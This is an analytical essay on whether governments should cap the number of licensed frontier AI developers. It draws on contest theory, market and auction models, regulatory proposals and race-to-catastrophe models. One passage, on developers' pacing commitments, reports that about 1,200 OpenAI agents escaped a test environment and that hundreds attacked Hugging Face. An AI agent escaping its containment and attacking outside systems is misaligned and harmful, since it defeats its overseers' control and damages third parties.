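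These gains can't be right, because total effort can't keep growing in proportion to the number of applicants when the budget is fixed. A contestant can always make no effort and lose nothing, so on average the contestants together won't spend more than the prize money. If a unit of effort costs even the ablest contestant £1, a budget of £500 buys at most 500 units on average, however many people apply.

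The problem already appears with four applicants. If the sponsor admits two of them, a contestant of ability one half who follows the formula for equilibrium effort spends £162 for an expected prize of £125, and would do better to spend nothing. The same is true with ten applicants and two places, where under the formula the most able possible contestant spends £828 to win £500.

Liu and colleagues derive the formula from a first-order condition, which rules out gains from small changes in effort but not from giving up altogether. The formula sets a contestant's effort by adding up how much effort contestants at each lower level of ability would make to get slightly ahead. A weak contestant who gets onto a very selective shortlist concludes that the other applicants are weak too, so it would make a lot of effort for a small lead. A strong contestant doesn't share that belief, but the formula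 sets its effort as if it did.

With three applicants and two places, the formula passes both tests, so choosing the best two of three does give an advantage. The results for large pools need new proofs, including the rule of two for the highest effort and the 10, 15 and 32 per cent figures for total effort.

### Which conditions favour a larger field

The table assumes that the sponsor can attract the contestants it wants and that admitting one more costs it little beyond the tries themselves.

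| Condition | What the sponsor wants | Best number of contestants |
|---|---|---|
| Each can make only a few tries, and results have a heavy tail | Best submission | More than two, possibly dozens |
| Each can make only a few tries, and results have a thin tail | Best submission | Slightly more than two (three to five in the examples) |
| Each can make unlimited tries | Best submission | Two, even with a heavy tail |
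| Quality is effort plus symmetric luck | Best submission at a given prize | At least three |
| Luck only affects the judging, and effort falls as rivals join | Best submission | Two |
| Luck has a failure rate that rises, as in the normal distribution | Total effort | As many as possible |
| Luck has a heavy tail with a falling failure rate | Total effort | Two |
| Abilities differ, and the sponsor can't tell who is good | Highest effort | More than two (ten beat three in the example) |
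| Abilities differ, and the sponsor can rank the applicants | Highest effort | Two out of three applicants; unproven for large pools |

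## From invited contestants to licensed AI developers

A cap on licences would stop the excluded developers from building frontier AI for any customer, whereas a railway that limited its contest to two engineers would have left others free to build locomotives for other lines. The cap is a much bigger step, and hardly anyone seems to have proposed it.

### Licences with and without a limit

Under a licence cap, a developer that meets every standard may still have to stay out because other firms hold all the licences. As of December 2026, no law limits the number of frontier developers in this way, and none of the main proposals specifies a number.

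People who call for AI licences usually mean something more like a driving licence, which anyone who passes the test can have. OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests that governments might license the release of frontier models, and perhaps their development. The campaign group ControlAI would license applicants that present detailed plans for managing risks, including procedures for shutting down a dangerous system. It would also license large data centres, so that nobody could train a frontier model unnoticed.

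In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposed regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which tests aircraft but doesn't limit the number of manufacturers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, none of which is a limit on the number of companies: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside each company, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and a slower pace at the frontier.

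Registration and audit duties are less demanding than a licence, since a developer doesn't need permission to start. The FRONTIER Act, a bill published in July 2026, would impose such duties. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would require transparency and incident reports from anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Roughly five companies would face the strictest duties and would have to retain an independent verification organisation for continuous assessment. The bill would license the verification organisations, not the developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

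Existing laws also work by imposing duties on developers. Tam's *United States* summarises the American rules. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. Congress has passed none of the federal bills, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents, but it does not limit the number of providers. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Australia plans similar duties for every frontier company that wants to operate there,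 though the government has not yet drafted the law.

The US government has restricted the release of AI models without a licensing law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, which removed them from public access. OpenAI then restricted the launch of its next model at the government's request until the administration allowed a wider release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events and argues that together they amount to licensing. But officials made these decisions one model at a time and did not limit how many companies could develop models. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes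 that a full licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation, so a cap presumably would too.

A single state-backed project would be stricter than any ordinary cap, because the government would choose the only developer and pay for its work. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, though it would have funded several companies. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The bill would in effect set a cap of zero, but only for developers of such systems.

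Finally, high costs can limit the number of developers even without a legal cap. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of US firms making frontier systems at five to ten, since each system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Compliance costs could reduce this number further, though the FRONTIER Act's thresholds would spare small developers most of these costs.

### The argument for a cap

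Someone who has read the contest literature might still argue that tournaments do best with few contestants, so governments should license few developers. The argument needs at least seven premises:

- The regulator wants the best possible output.
- The regulator sets the prize.
- The prize does not depend on how many developers have licences.
- The losers' work has no value.
- The regulator can identify the ablest developers, or they will pay for entry.
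- Unlicensed and foreign developers cannot compete.
- Licensees do not collude.

### What the regulator wants and what it controls

A government may well want the best possible AI, because its hospitals and companies would benefit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* notes that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. But the people who propose licences mostly want to prevent disasters, which is also the purpose of the FRONTIER Act, and OpenAI itself now wants limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A theorem about getting the best innovation would not give a regulator with these aims a reason for a cap, though the regulator might have other reasons.

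The regulator also has limited control over the prize. It can tax developers, subsidise them or buy from them, but customers and investors decide most of what they can earn. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says Anthropic has boasted of a $30 trillion total addressable market, meaning the revenue it might earn if it won every possible customer. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, the company has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of that.

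In Taylor's model, too large a prize makes contestants search too much. If the market already offers frontier developers a larger prize than a sponsor would, they may be doing too much research, and a cap that makes each of them try harder would not help.

### How a cap changes the prize

In the contest models, a sponsor can change the number of contestants without changing the prize. In a market, fewer sellers can charge higher prices, so a cap on the number of developers also makes the prize larger.

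A textbook market with identical firms shows by how much. Each firm chooses how much to sell, and the price falls as total sales rise. McAfee uses a version in which the price is 1 − Q, where Q is total sales, and serving another customer costs nothing. If a firm already sells q units, one more unit brings in the price but slightly lowers what the firm earns on the rest, so it stops when 1 − Q = q. With n identical firms, Q = nq, so each firm sells 1/(n + 1) at a price of 1/(n + 1). Its profit is therefore

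1/(n + 1)².

If a single seller would earn £100 billion in this market, two would earn £44 billion each, three £25 billion and ten £3.3 billion. Cutting the number of sellers from ten to two multiplies each remaining seller's profit by more than thirteen.

But a licensee earns this profit just for being in the market. Its effort depends on the extra profit it would make by winning the research contest. Suppose the winner's AI is worth more to every customer than the losers', by a share d of the highest price anyone would pay for it. The winner then sells (1 + (n − 1)d)/(n + 1) and each loser (1 − 2d)/(n + 1), and each firm's profit is the square of what it sells. The difference between the winner's profit and a loser's is

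d·(2 + (n − 3)d)/(n + 1).

If d reaches one half, the losers sell nothing and the difference is 1/4 for any n, which is the whole profit of a single seller. The premise of a fixed prize is therefore correct when the winner takes the whole market. With a smaller lead, the prize shrinks as the number of licensees grows.

The table uses an invented lead of one tenth and assumes that developers compete as in the lottery contest. Figures are in billions of pounds.

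| Licensees | Profit of each if all are equally good | Extra profit from winning | Research by each | Total research | Total research if the winner takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.4 | 25.3 | 6.3 | 12.7 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 4.4 | 13.3 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 11.1 | 14.7 | 2.3 | 11.7 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 9.8 | 0.9 | 8.8 | 90.0 |

If the winner takes everything, total research keeps growing with the number of licensees, as in the original lottery contest. But if the other licensees also get something, total research is highest with three. Dropping the winner-takes-everything assumption therefore strengthens the case for a small field, at least for a regulator that cares only about the amount of research. If each pound buys an independent try, three licensees also produce the best result.

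But the extra research is expensive. If there are two licensees, each earns about £28 billion even if it loses, compared with only £2 billion if there are ten. So most of what licensees gain from the cap is a reward for having a licence.

A lone licensee may do more research than a contest model predicts. A lone contestant would do no research, because it wins anyway, but a lone licensee would still earn £19 billion more by making the same improvement to its own AI, since customers would pay more for it. However, it would have no rival pushing it to do more.

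High compliance costs raise the surviving firms' profits too, but they use up part of the gain. Suppose, leaving research aside, that it costs each firm £10 billion to compete in this market, and that five firms can then cover their costs. An extra £2 billion of compliance costs per firm would drive one out and leave the other four with profits of £4 billion each. A legal cap of four without the extra costs would leave them £6 billion each, so incumbents should prefer the cap.

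### The losers' work and the choice of licensees

The railway at Rainhill had little use for the engines that lost. An AI system a few months behind the best is still good enough for many purposes, and it keeps the leader's price down. Frontier AI would be more like Rainhill if customers abandoned every system but the best. Leads do change hands quickly, and according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November 2026 that US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Losers may also discover things that others can use. Amodei says that part of Anthropic's strategy is to publish technical safety methods that other companies can adopt. A government that benefits from all this work is more like the firm with a sales contest than the railway, and in the lottery contest with a fixed prize, such a designer should admit more contestants.

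Good developers may be easier to pick than good locomotive engineers, because the developers already have products on sale. The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear US leaders, and few people would object to that list. But a cap has to pick the best developers of the future. A government that licensed the leading laboratories in 2020 could not have included Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. Revenue and spending thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act are reasonable for deciding who should pay for audits, but using them to allocate scarce licences would reward size and exclude a small laboratory with a better approach.

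A regulator with a short list of leading developers would still not know how many of them to license. In Fullerton and McAfee's model, the best number depends on the gaps between contestants' costs, which the regulator would need to know even when the ranking is obvious.

### Developers outside the scheme

A cap can limit competition only if developers can't build frontier systems without a licence. The high cost of these systems makes that more plausible than for ordinary software, because a developer needs a large data centre, which is hard to hide. ControlAI would also require every data centre above 10^17 operations per second to track its hardware and know its customers.

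Two objections concern enforcement. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* points out that malicious developers can ignore a licensing requirement. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* adds that AI, unlike the airwaves, is not scarce, because anyone can download open-source models and improve them. Both objections are weaker against a cap on the most expensive systems than against licences for AI in general.

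Foreign developers are a harder problem because a US cap would not bind them. The Center for American Progress lists the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among those building frontier models, and Amodei estimates that US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the government licenses only two domestic developers, but three foreign ones can also sell to their customers. The market then has five sellers, and each licensee in the example earns £11 billion instead of the £44 billion it would earn without foreign competition.

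The government could ban foreign systems from its own market, but it couldn't stop their developers from doing research or selling elsewhere. Licensees that export would still compete with those developers abroad.

### Collusion between licensees

Contest models assume that each contestant chooses its effort separately. Licensees would find it hard to agree to do less research, because none could easily see whether a rival was keeping to the agreement. If one of two licensees stopped trying, the other could win with very little effort, so both would be tempted to cheat. Competition law also forbids such agreements.

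A cap makes agreements to limit research spending more attractive, however. In the example, two identical licensees spend £6.3 billion each on research and have even chances of winning. If both spent almost nothing, their chances would still be even, and each would save nearly all of that money. Developers also compete again with every new release, so if one cheats on the agreement, the other can punish it by returning to full competition.

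An agreement on prices is harder to sustain among more licensees. In the textbook market, a licensee that breaks the agreement gains now but later loses its share of the profit a single seller would make. Two licensees can sustain the agreement if each values next period's profit at 53 per cent or more of this period's. Ten licensees can sustain it only if each values next period's profit at 75 per cent or more. If a period is a few months long, most companies would meet either threshold, but ten companies are also harder to organise and monitor.

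A regulator could reduce this risk by inspecting research budgets, but it would then need to supervise effort, which a tournament is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Buying a system from a few laboratories

The contest results fit much better when a government wants a particular system and invites a few laboratories to develop it. The government is then the sponsor, because it specifies what it wants, sets the prize and uses the winning system.

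The US Air Force's 1991 fighter competition satisfies nearly all seven premises. Fullerton and colleagues report that Lockheed won with its F-22. The Air Force had narrowed the field to two teams in 1986, one led by Lockheed and the other by Northrop. It wanted only one design, and the size of its order did not depend on how many teams had built prototypes. The losing aircraft had no other obvious buyer. The Air Force could also judge who was able to build a fighter, exclude foreign companies and watch for collusion.

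Even this case only loosely matches any particular theorem. In Fullerton and McAfee's model the sponsor charges contestants for entry, whereas the Air Force paid each team about $690 million towards its prototype. Che and Gale's model has no entry fees, but it leaves out luck, which surely matters when a team designs a new aircraft. A third prototype at the same price would have cost less than one per cent of the $90 billion production contract. If it had improved the chosen aircraft by that much, a third team would have been worth paying for. The competition is therefore evidence that two contestants can be enough, but not that two was the best number.

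A tournament can also save the buyer much of the cost of supervision. Fullerton and colleagues cite a 1992 Carnegie Commission estimate that regulatory oversight cost the Department of Defense about 40 per cent of its acquisition budget.

Current defence contracts for AI look different. In 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The department was mostly buying access to general-purpose systems that the companies also sell to others, and it could give one company a contract without denying one to another. The contracts are also small compared with what the companies can earn commercially. Common Dreams cites a report that Anthropic's planned share offering would value the company at nearly $2 trillion. A developer in that position will not base its research spending on one defence contract.

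These contracts show why a buyer wants more than one supplier. The Center for American Progress describes a dispute in which the government acted against Anthropic for trying to negotiate its contract for classified systems. The next day, the Department of Defense signed a contract with OpenAI for similar services. With only one possible supplier, it would have had to bargain. But the dispute also gives suppliers a reason to invest less in meeting the buyer's needs if they expect the buyer to treat them badly.

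A closer match would be a government order for a system with no civilian market, such as one that finds faults in a particular weapon's software. The government could invite two or three laboratories to build prototypes and award the contract to the one with the best prototype. It could do this without a licence cap, since laboratories it didn't invite would remain free to build anything else.

### Selling a fixed number of licences

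If a government did fix the number of developers, it could auction the licences. In Fullerton and McAfee's model, a small field saves the sponsor money largely because contestants pay to enter. An auction also spares officials from choosing the firms. The problems of using an auction to select the ablest firms would remain, and a market raises some new ones.

A company may buy a licence to keep a rival out. McAfee notes that an incumbent monopolist should outbid any newcomer for new capacity. In the example, a lone incumbent earns £100 billion and would earn £44 billion if a second developer entered. It would therefore pay up to £56 billion for the second licence, while the newcomer would pay at most £44 billion. Limiting each company to one licence prevents this, unless the newcomer is secretly working for the incumbent.

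With two incumbents, the newcomer can win even without such a rule. A third licence is worth £25 billion to the newcomer, but keeping the newcomer out is worth only £19 billion to each incumbent, and each would like the other to pay for it. The incumbents could still win if they colluded, because together they would gain £39 billion from keeping the newcomer out. McAfee finds a similar pattern in auctions of productive capacity, where small firms tend to outbid large ones unless the market is close to a monopoly.

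Real auctions give some support to this. Hong Kong's established mobile phone companies opposed the auction of more radio spectrum, although they could have bid in it, and companies that wanted to enter the market supported it. When Mexico auctioned 80 licences for microwave links, 14 companies won spectrum, and the limits on how much one company could hold did not matter. McAfee takes this as evidence that auctions need not produce excessive concentration. However, frontier AI certainly has serious economies of scale, which McAfee says microwave links lack.

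The minimum price also matters a great deal in an auction with few bidders. When a company that McAfee co-owned advised on the sale of Mexican mines, the minimum price with the highest expected revenue had less than a 40 per cent chance of producing a sale. The company recommended a lower one with an 80 per cent chance. If a government offered three licences to about five developers and set the minimum too high, one licence could go unsold, making the cap tighter than the government intended.

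The government's interest in revenue may be the biggest difficulty. If enough identical developers bid, each licence sells for what its holder expects to earn after paying for research. In the example with a lead of one tenth, two licences would bring in about £70 billion and ten about £22 billion. The treasury would always prefer fewer licences, because buyers are paying for the right to charge their customers more. By contrast, the railway's entry fees recovered only part of its prize.

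### What customers lose

With two sellers, the price in the textbook market is a third of the highest price any customer would pay; with ten, it is one eleventh. Cutting the field from ten to two therefore costs customers about £76 billion, before counting any improvement in the AI. Of this, £56 billion goes to the licensees as profit. The other £20 billion is lost because some people who would have bought at the lower price go without. In return, total research rises by less than £4 billion.

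A defender of the cap could reply that this research might be worth many times its cost, and that the government could regulate prices or tax the profits. A £4 billion increase in research would need to produce more than £24 billion of benefits to cover the lost sales and its own cost, which is quite possible for AI. But the government could pay for £4 billion of research directly, without limiting who may sell. Price regulation would protect customers, but it would also reduce the reward for winning that motivated the extra research.

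Supporters also reply that a cap would change little because only five to ten US firms make frontier systems. This is true of a cap of ten, but a cap that excludes no firm can't make any firm try harder either, so supporters can't claim both that it is harmless and that it improves innovation.

### Who would write the rules

The other common objection is regulatory capture, in which companies come to control their own regulation. When Amodei called for the government to be able to block dangerous releases, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow down. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has called pre-release approval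 a "DMV for AI", after the US offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicts long delays and "pure regulatory capture", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges the accusation and says Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit". Readers can reasonably doubt a company's account of its own motives, but its proposals are better evidence. Standards that any developer can meet protect incumbents less than a fixed number of places would. The FRONTIER Act also puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies. As for delays, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which developers may release a model if the government's evaluators miss a deadline. That would shorten the queue, but an understaffed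 agency would then let models through untested.

These replies work for open licences, but a cap is much more vulnerable to capture. Suppose five identical developers want three licences, each worth about £18 billion after research costs, and officials favour whoever lobbies hardest. This lobbying is an all-pay auction, so the developers would together spend about £55 billion on it. The three winners would then spend £13 billion on research. Auctioning the licences would turn the lobbying money into public revenue, but companies would still lobby over the number of licences and the conditions for bidding.

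A cap would also give officials a lot of power over the companies they admit. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could block one company's model and allow a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family has invested. It wants Congress to require disclosure, access to the courts and the possibility of a congressional override. Those safeguards would help under a cap too, but a court can more easily decide whether a developer met a published standard than whether it deserved the third licence over a rival.

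In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes moving the decision further from politicians. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The certifiers might become too friendly with the companies that pay them, but there would be no cap on the number of certified developers, and those rejected could still enter the market.

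## Capping the field when the aim is a slower or safer race

In the contest models, small fields are best because they give the sponsor more research, or better results, for its money. A regulator who thinks AI is advancing too fast wants less research, so a number that suits a sponsor like the railway could be wrong for the regulator. Whether a cap would help depends on which part of the race is dangerous.

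### What a cap does to the pace

Suppose ten identical developers compete for a fixed prize and the government cuts the field to two. Total effort falls from 90 to 50 per cent of the prize in the lottery contest but stays the same on average in the all-pay auction. Each remaining developer works harder in both.

A regulator who wants less total research should therefore favour the cap if AI research resembles a lottery contest, but should expect no effect if it resembles an all-pay auction. If the regulator worries about how capable the best system becomes, the cap still helps in the lottery contest, where the best result depends on the total number of tries. In the all-pay auction it backfires, because it raises the highest effort from 53 to 67 per cent of the prize. A regulator who fears haste inside each company has reason to dislike the cap in both cases.

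These results assume a fixed prize. In the earlier market example, where losing developers keep some customers, the same cut raised total research by more than 40 per cent, so a cap meant to slow the race would speed it up.

These models also leave out safety. A developer can often move faster by testing less, and the number of rivals may affect how much testing it skips.

### Racing to the precipice

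*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability equally likely to be anything from zero to µ, and chooses a safety level s between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

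A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e is zero, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is one, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the gain is s·e/µ for each unit of safety given up. The cost is a greater chance of disaster, but the team's own safety matters only if it wins, which happens one time in n. Setting the gain equal to this cost of 1/n gives

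s = µ/(e·n),

or full safety if µ is at least e·n. So extra rivals don't make corner-cutting more rewarding in this case. They make each team less likely to be the one whose corner-cutting matters.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of one, so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs to consider only the second team, which trails it by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. These payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, so at that level of safety the second team gains nothing by overtaking. A larger field tends to have a smaller gap at the top, so the leader takes more risk.

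The table uses their formulas to give the probability of disaster when enmity is one half. A µ of 1 means skimping on safety can make up for any lack of skill, and a µ of 5 means skill matters much more.

| Teams | µ = 1, nobody knows | µ = 1, own capability known | µ = 1, all known | µ = 5, own capability known | µ = 5, all known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 1% | 22% |
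| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% | 17% | 38% |

When µ is 1, cutting the field from ten teams to two greatly lowers the risk. The rule that more teams are worse has two exceptions, however. The first is when µ is 5 and teams know only their own capability. Five teams are then safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. With ten teams, competitive pressure outweighs this effect, but when µ is 8, ten teams are also safer than two. The second exception is when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. The formula from Armstrong and colleagues then gives no risk until the number of teams exceeds µ/e, although they write that extra teams always add danger in this case.

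Enmity and the number of teams enter that formula only as the product e·n, so a regulator who halves enmity reduces risk exactly as much as one who halves the field. With ten teams and a µ of 1, lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.1 removes the risk without excluding any team. The paper suggests sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, and where it does support having fewer teams, it favors mergers over exclusion.

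The model is very stylised. It has one winner and no passage of time, and a single number, µ, sets how much speed a team can gain by being careless. Nobody has measured that number for AI.

### Where later models disagree

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people across a wide range of mental work.) In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts some resources from safety to speed, which raises the risk. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hit them anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the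 number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is about as close as this literature comes to recommending a cap.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each laboratory has its own computing power instead of a share of a fixed pool. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates software engineering for AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower lets safety knowledge build up before the dangerous stages, but a laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

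A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. With N laboratories, the required reduction in cumulative hazard (roughly, the expected number of catastrophes) is

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly the chance of winning depends on arrival dates, and π is the prize as a share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. The first term grows with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from, even after allowing for the fall in π as laboratories join.

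In Gan's main example, the requirement is 5.0 per cent a month with two laboratories, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. Laboratories devote 11 per cent of their computing power to capability research when there are two of them, 50 per cent when there are three and 95 per cent when there are four. They can't use more than 95 per cent because 5 per cent always goes to safety. The probability of catastrophe is 6 per cent with one laboratory, 53 with two, 75 with three and 81 with four or five. By the same formula, a cut from ten laboratories to four would achieve nothing, because laboratories would devote the maximum to capability research in both cases.

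Gan takes the 75 per cent as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that three laboratories spend half their computing power on research. The resulting levels are therefore weak evidence about the real world. The comparisons between them are more interesting, but they depend on the assumption that adding a laboratory adds danger only if the others change their behaviour. If each laboratory also adds a fixed hazard of its own, each may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

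Competition can also make companies too slow. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can release a possibly unsafe system now or test it first. If being first wins customers, both may release too early. But if their systems are similar and testing is unreliable, each may prefer to wait and see how the other's release turns out. The model compares two competing firms with two that maximise joint profit, so a regulator can't use it to predict what ten firms would do.

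### Fewer parties to an agreement

A cap might help in a different way, by making it easier for developers to agree to slow down. Suppose n identical developers have such an agreement and each earns 1/n of the industry's profit in every period. One that breaks it takes the whole profit once, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. If w is the weight a developer puts on next period's profit relative to this period's, keeping the agreement is worth

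(1/n)·(1 + w + w² + …) = 1/(n(1 − w)),

and breaking it is worth 1. The agreement holds if w is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two developers, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. The earlier example of price-fixing had a lower threshold for ten because cheating there won only part of the market, and cheats still earned something afterwards.

A period here is the time the other developers take to notice cheating and respond. If developers value next year's profit at 90 per cent of this year's and discover cheating after a year, at most ten of them can sustain the agreement. If discovery takes two years, they value profit after that delay at only 81 per cent, and at most five can sustain it. Better monitoring can therefore partly substitute for a cap.

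This depends on the assumption that a developer that cheats wins only once. If cheating gives it a permanent lead, it also takes everything in every later period, and no weight on the future is high enough to keep even two developers from cheating. People who expect AI to speed up its own development have reason to fear this.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government involvement. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both firms race and by 10 per cent if both keep to the pace of safety research. The firms are then better off keeping to that pace together if racing would carry a disaster risk of more than about 10 per cent a year.

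Whether two firms race or pace themselves depends on the level of risk. If firms respond only to the current state of the race, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, so the firms may race even though pacing would be better for them. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If safety research moves at half a firm's top speed, a firm that can hide its progress for six months can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts.

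Having fewer developers also makes it more likely that when one slows down, the others do too. In Gan's model with N developers, if one slows slightly, its rivals also slow when the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that every developer keeps whether it wins or loses. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. The multiple is zero for two developers, so the rival always slows, but it is 3 for three developers and 80 for ten.

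However, two companies would need the government's help with the legal problem as much as ten would. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, US competition law may treat an agreement to slow development as one to restrict output, and existing exemptions give only partial protection.

### What developers say they would do

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

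This fits the models, in which each contestant would slow down if the others did. But the signatories disagree on the method. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants the laboratories to design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather plan than panic.

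*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Amodei had started this with a three-step proposal that day. The first step would put independent evaluators inside each company, with access much like an employee's. That would shorten how long a company could hide its progress, and Fudenberg and Koh name embedded evaluators as a way to make pacing easier to sustain.

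Endorsements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do when a rival pulls ahead. OpenAI's actions that summer are better evidence. In July, about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on its next model, according to Holland & Knight, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. A developer may therefore slow down alone after a visible failure, which fits a model where high risk favours pacing. It is less clear that one would do so before a failure, or for long.

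The employees did not ask for fewer developers, and Amodei's principles for legislation do not include reducing their number. The White House Accord, which followed on 29 September, commits its signatories to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight but does not mention speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because each laboratory would gain as much as before by going faster.

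### What a smaller field gives up

With only two developers, a government that loses confidence in one has a single alternative, and the pair could resist rules they dislike. If AI becomes as powerful as the race models assume, this would leave two companies with a lot of influence. The Civitas Institute, a think tank, has published an argument that protecting incumbents leads to stagnation, whether the protection comes from mergers or regulation. A regulator who wants slower progress might welcome some stagnation, but presumably not in safety research.

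The number of developers may matter most for safety. If each developer tries a different approach to making AI safe, each approach has a 20 per cent chance of working, and developers share whatever works, then the chance that at least one approach succeeds is 36 per cent with two developers and 89 per cent with ten. But the risk of accidents also grows with the number of developers. If each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 per cent with two developers and 40 per cent with ten. Having more developers is an advantage only if good methods spread before the accidents happen.

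In practice, developers' approaches are not independent. Choi and colleagues point out that many AI systems build on the same few models and may inherit the same faults. They also find that similarity makes a premature release more likely. If one firm's system turns out to be safe, its rival's probably is too, so a firm that waits is more likely to face an established competitor. A cap that left two companies with much the same methods could increase the risk of premature release.

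A national cap would not bind foreign developers, who could cancel the benefit. If three similar laboratories abroad kept racing against two licensees, Gan's figure for five laboratories would apply, and the risk would be 81 per cent instead of 53. This is one reason the July statement calls for an international effort.

### Acting on the race directly

In both standard contest models, effort is proportional to the prize. In a lottery contest with ten contestants, cutting the prize by 44 per cent would reduce total effort as much as capping the field at two. In the all-pay auction, the same cut would reduce total effort by 44 per cent, while a cap would leave it unchanged. Cutting the prize would also reduce every developer's effort, whereas a cap increases the effort of those who remain.

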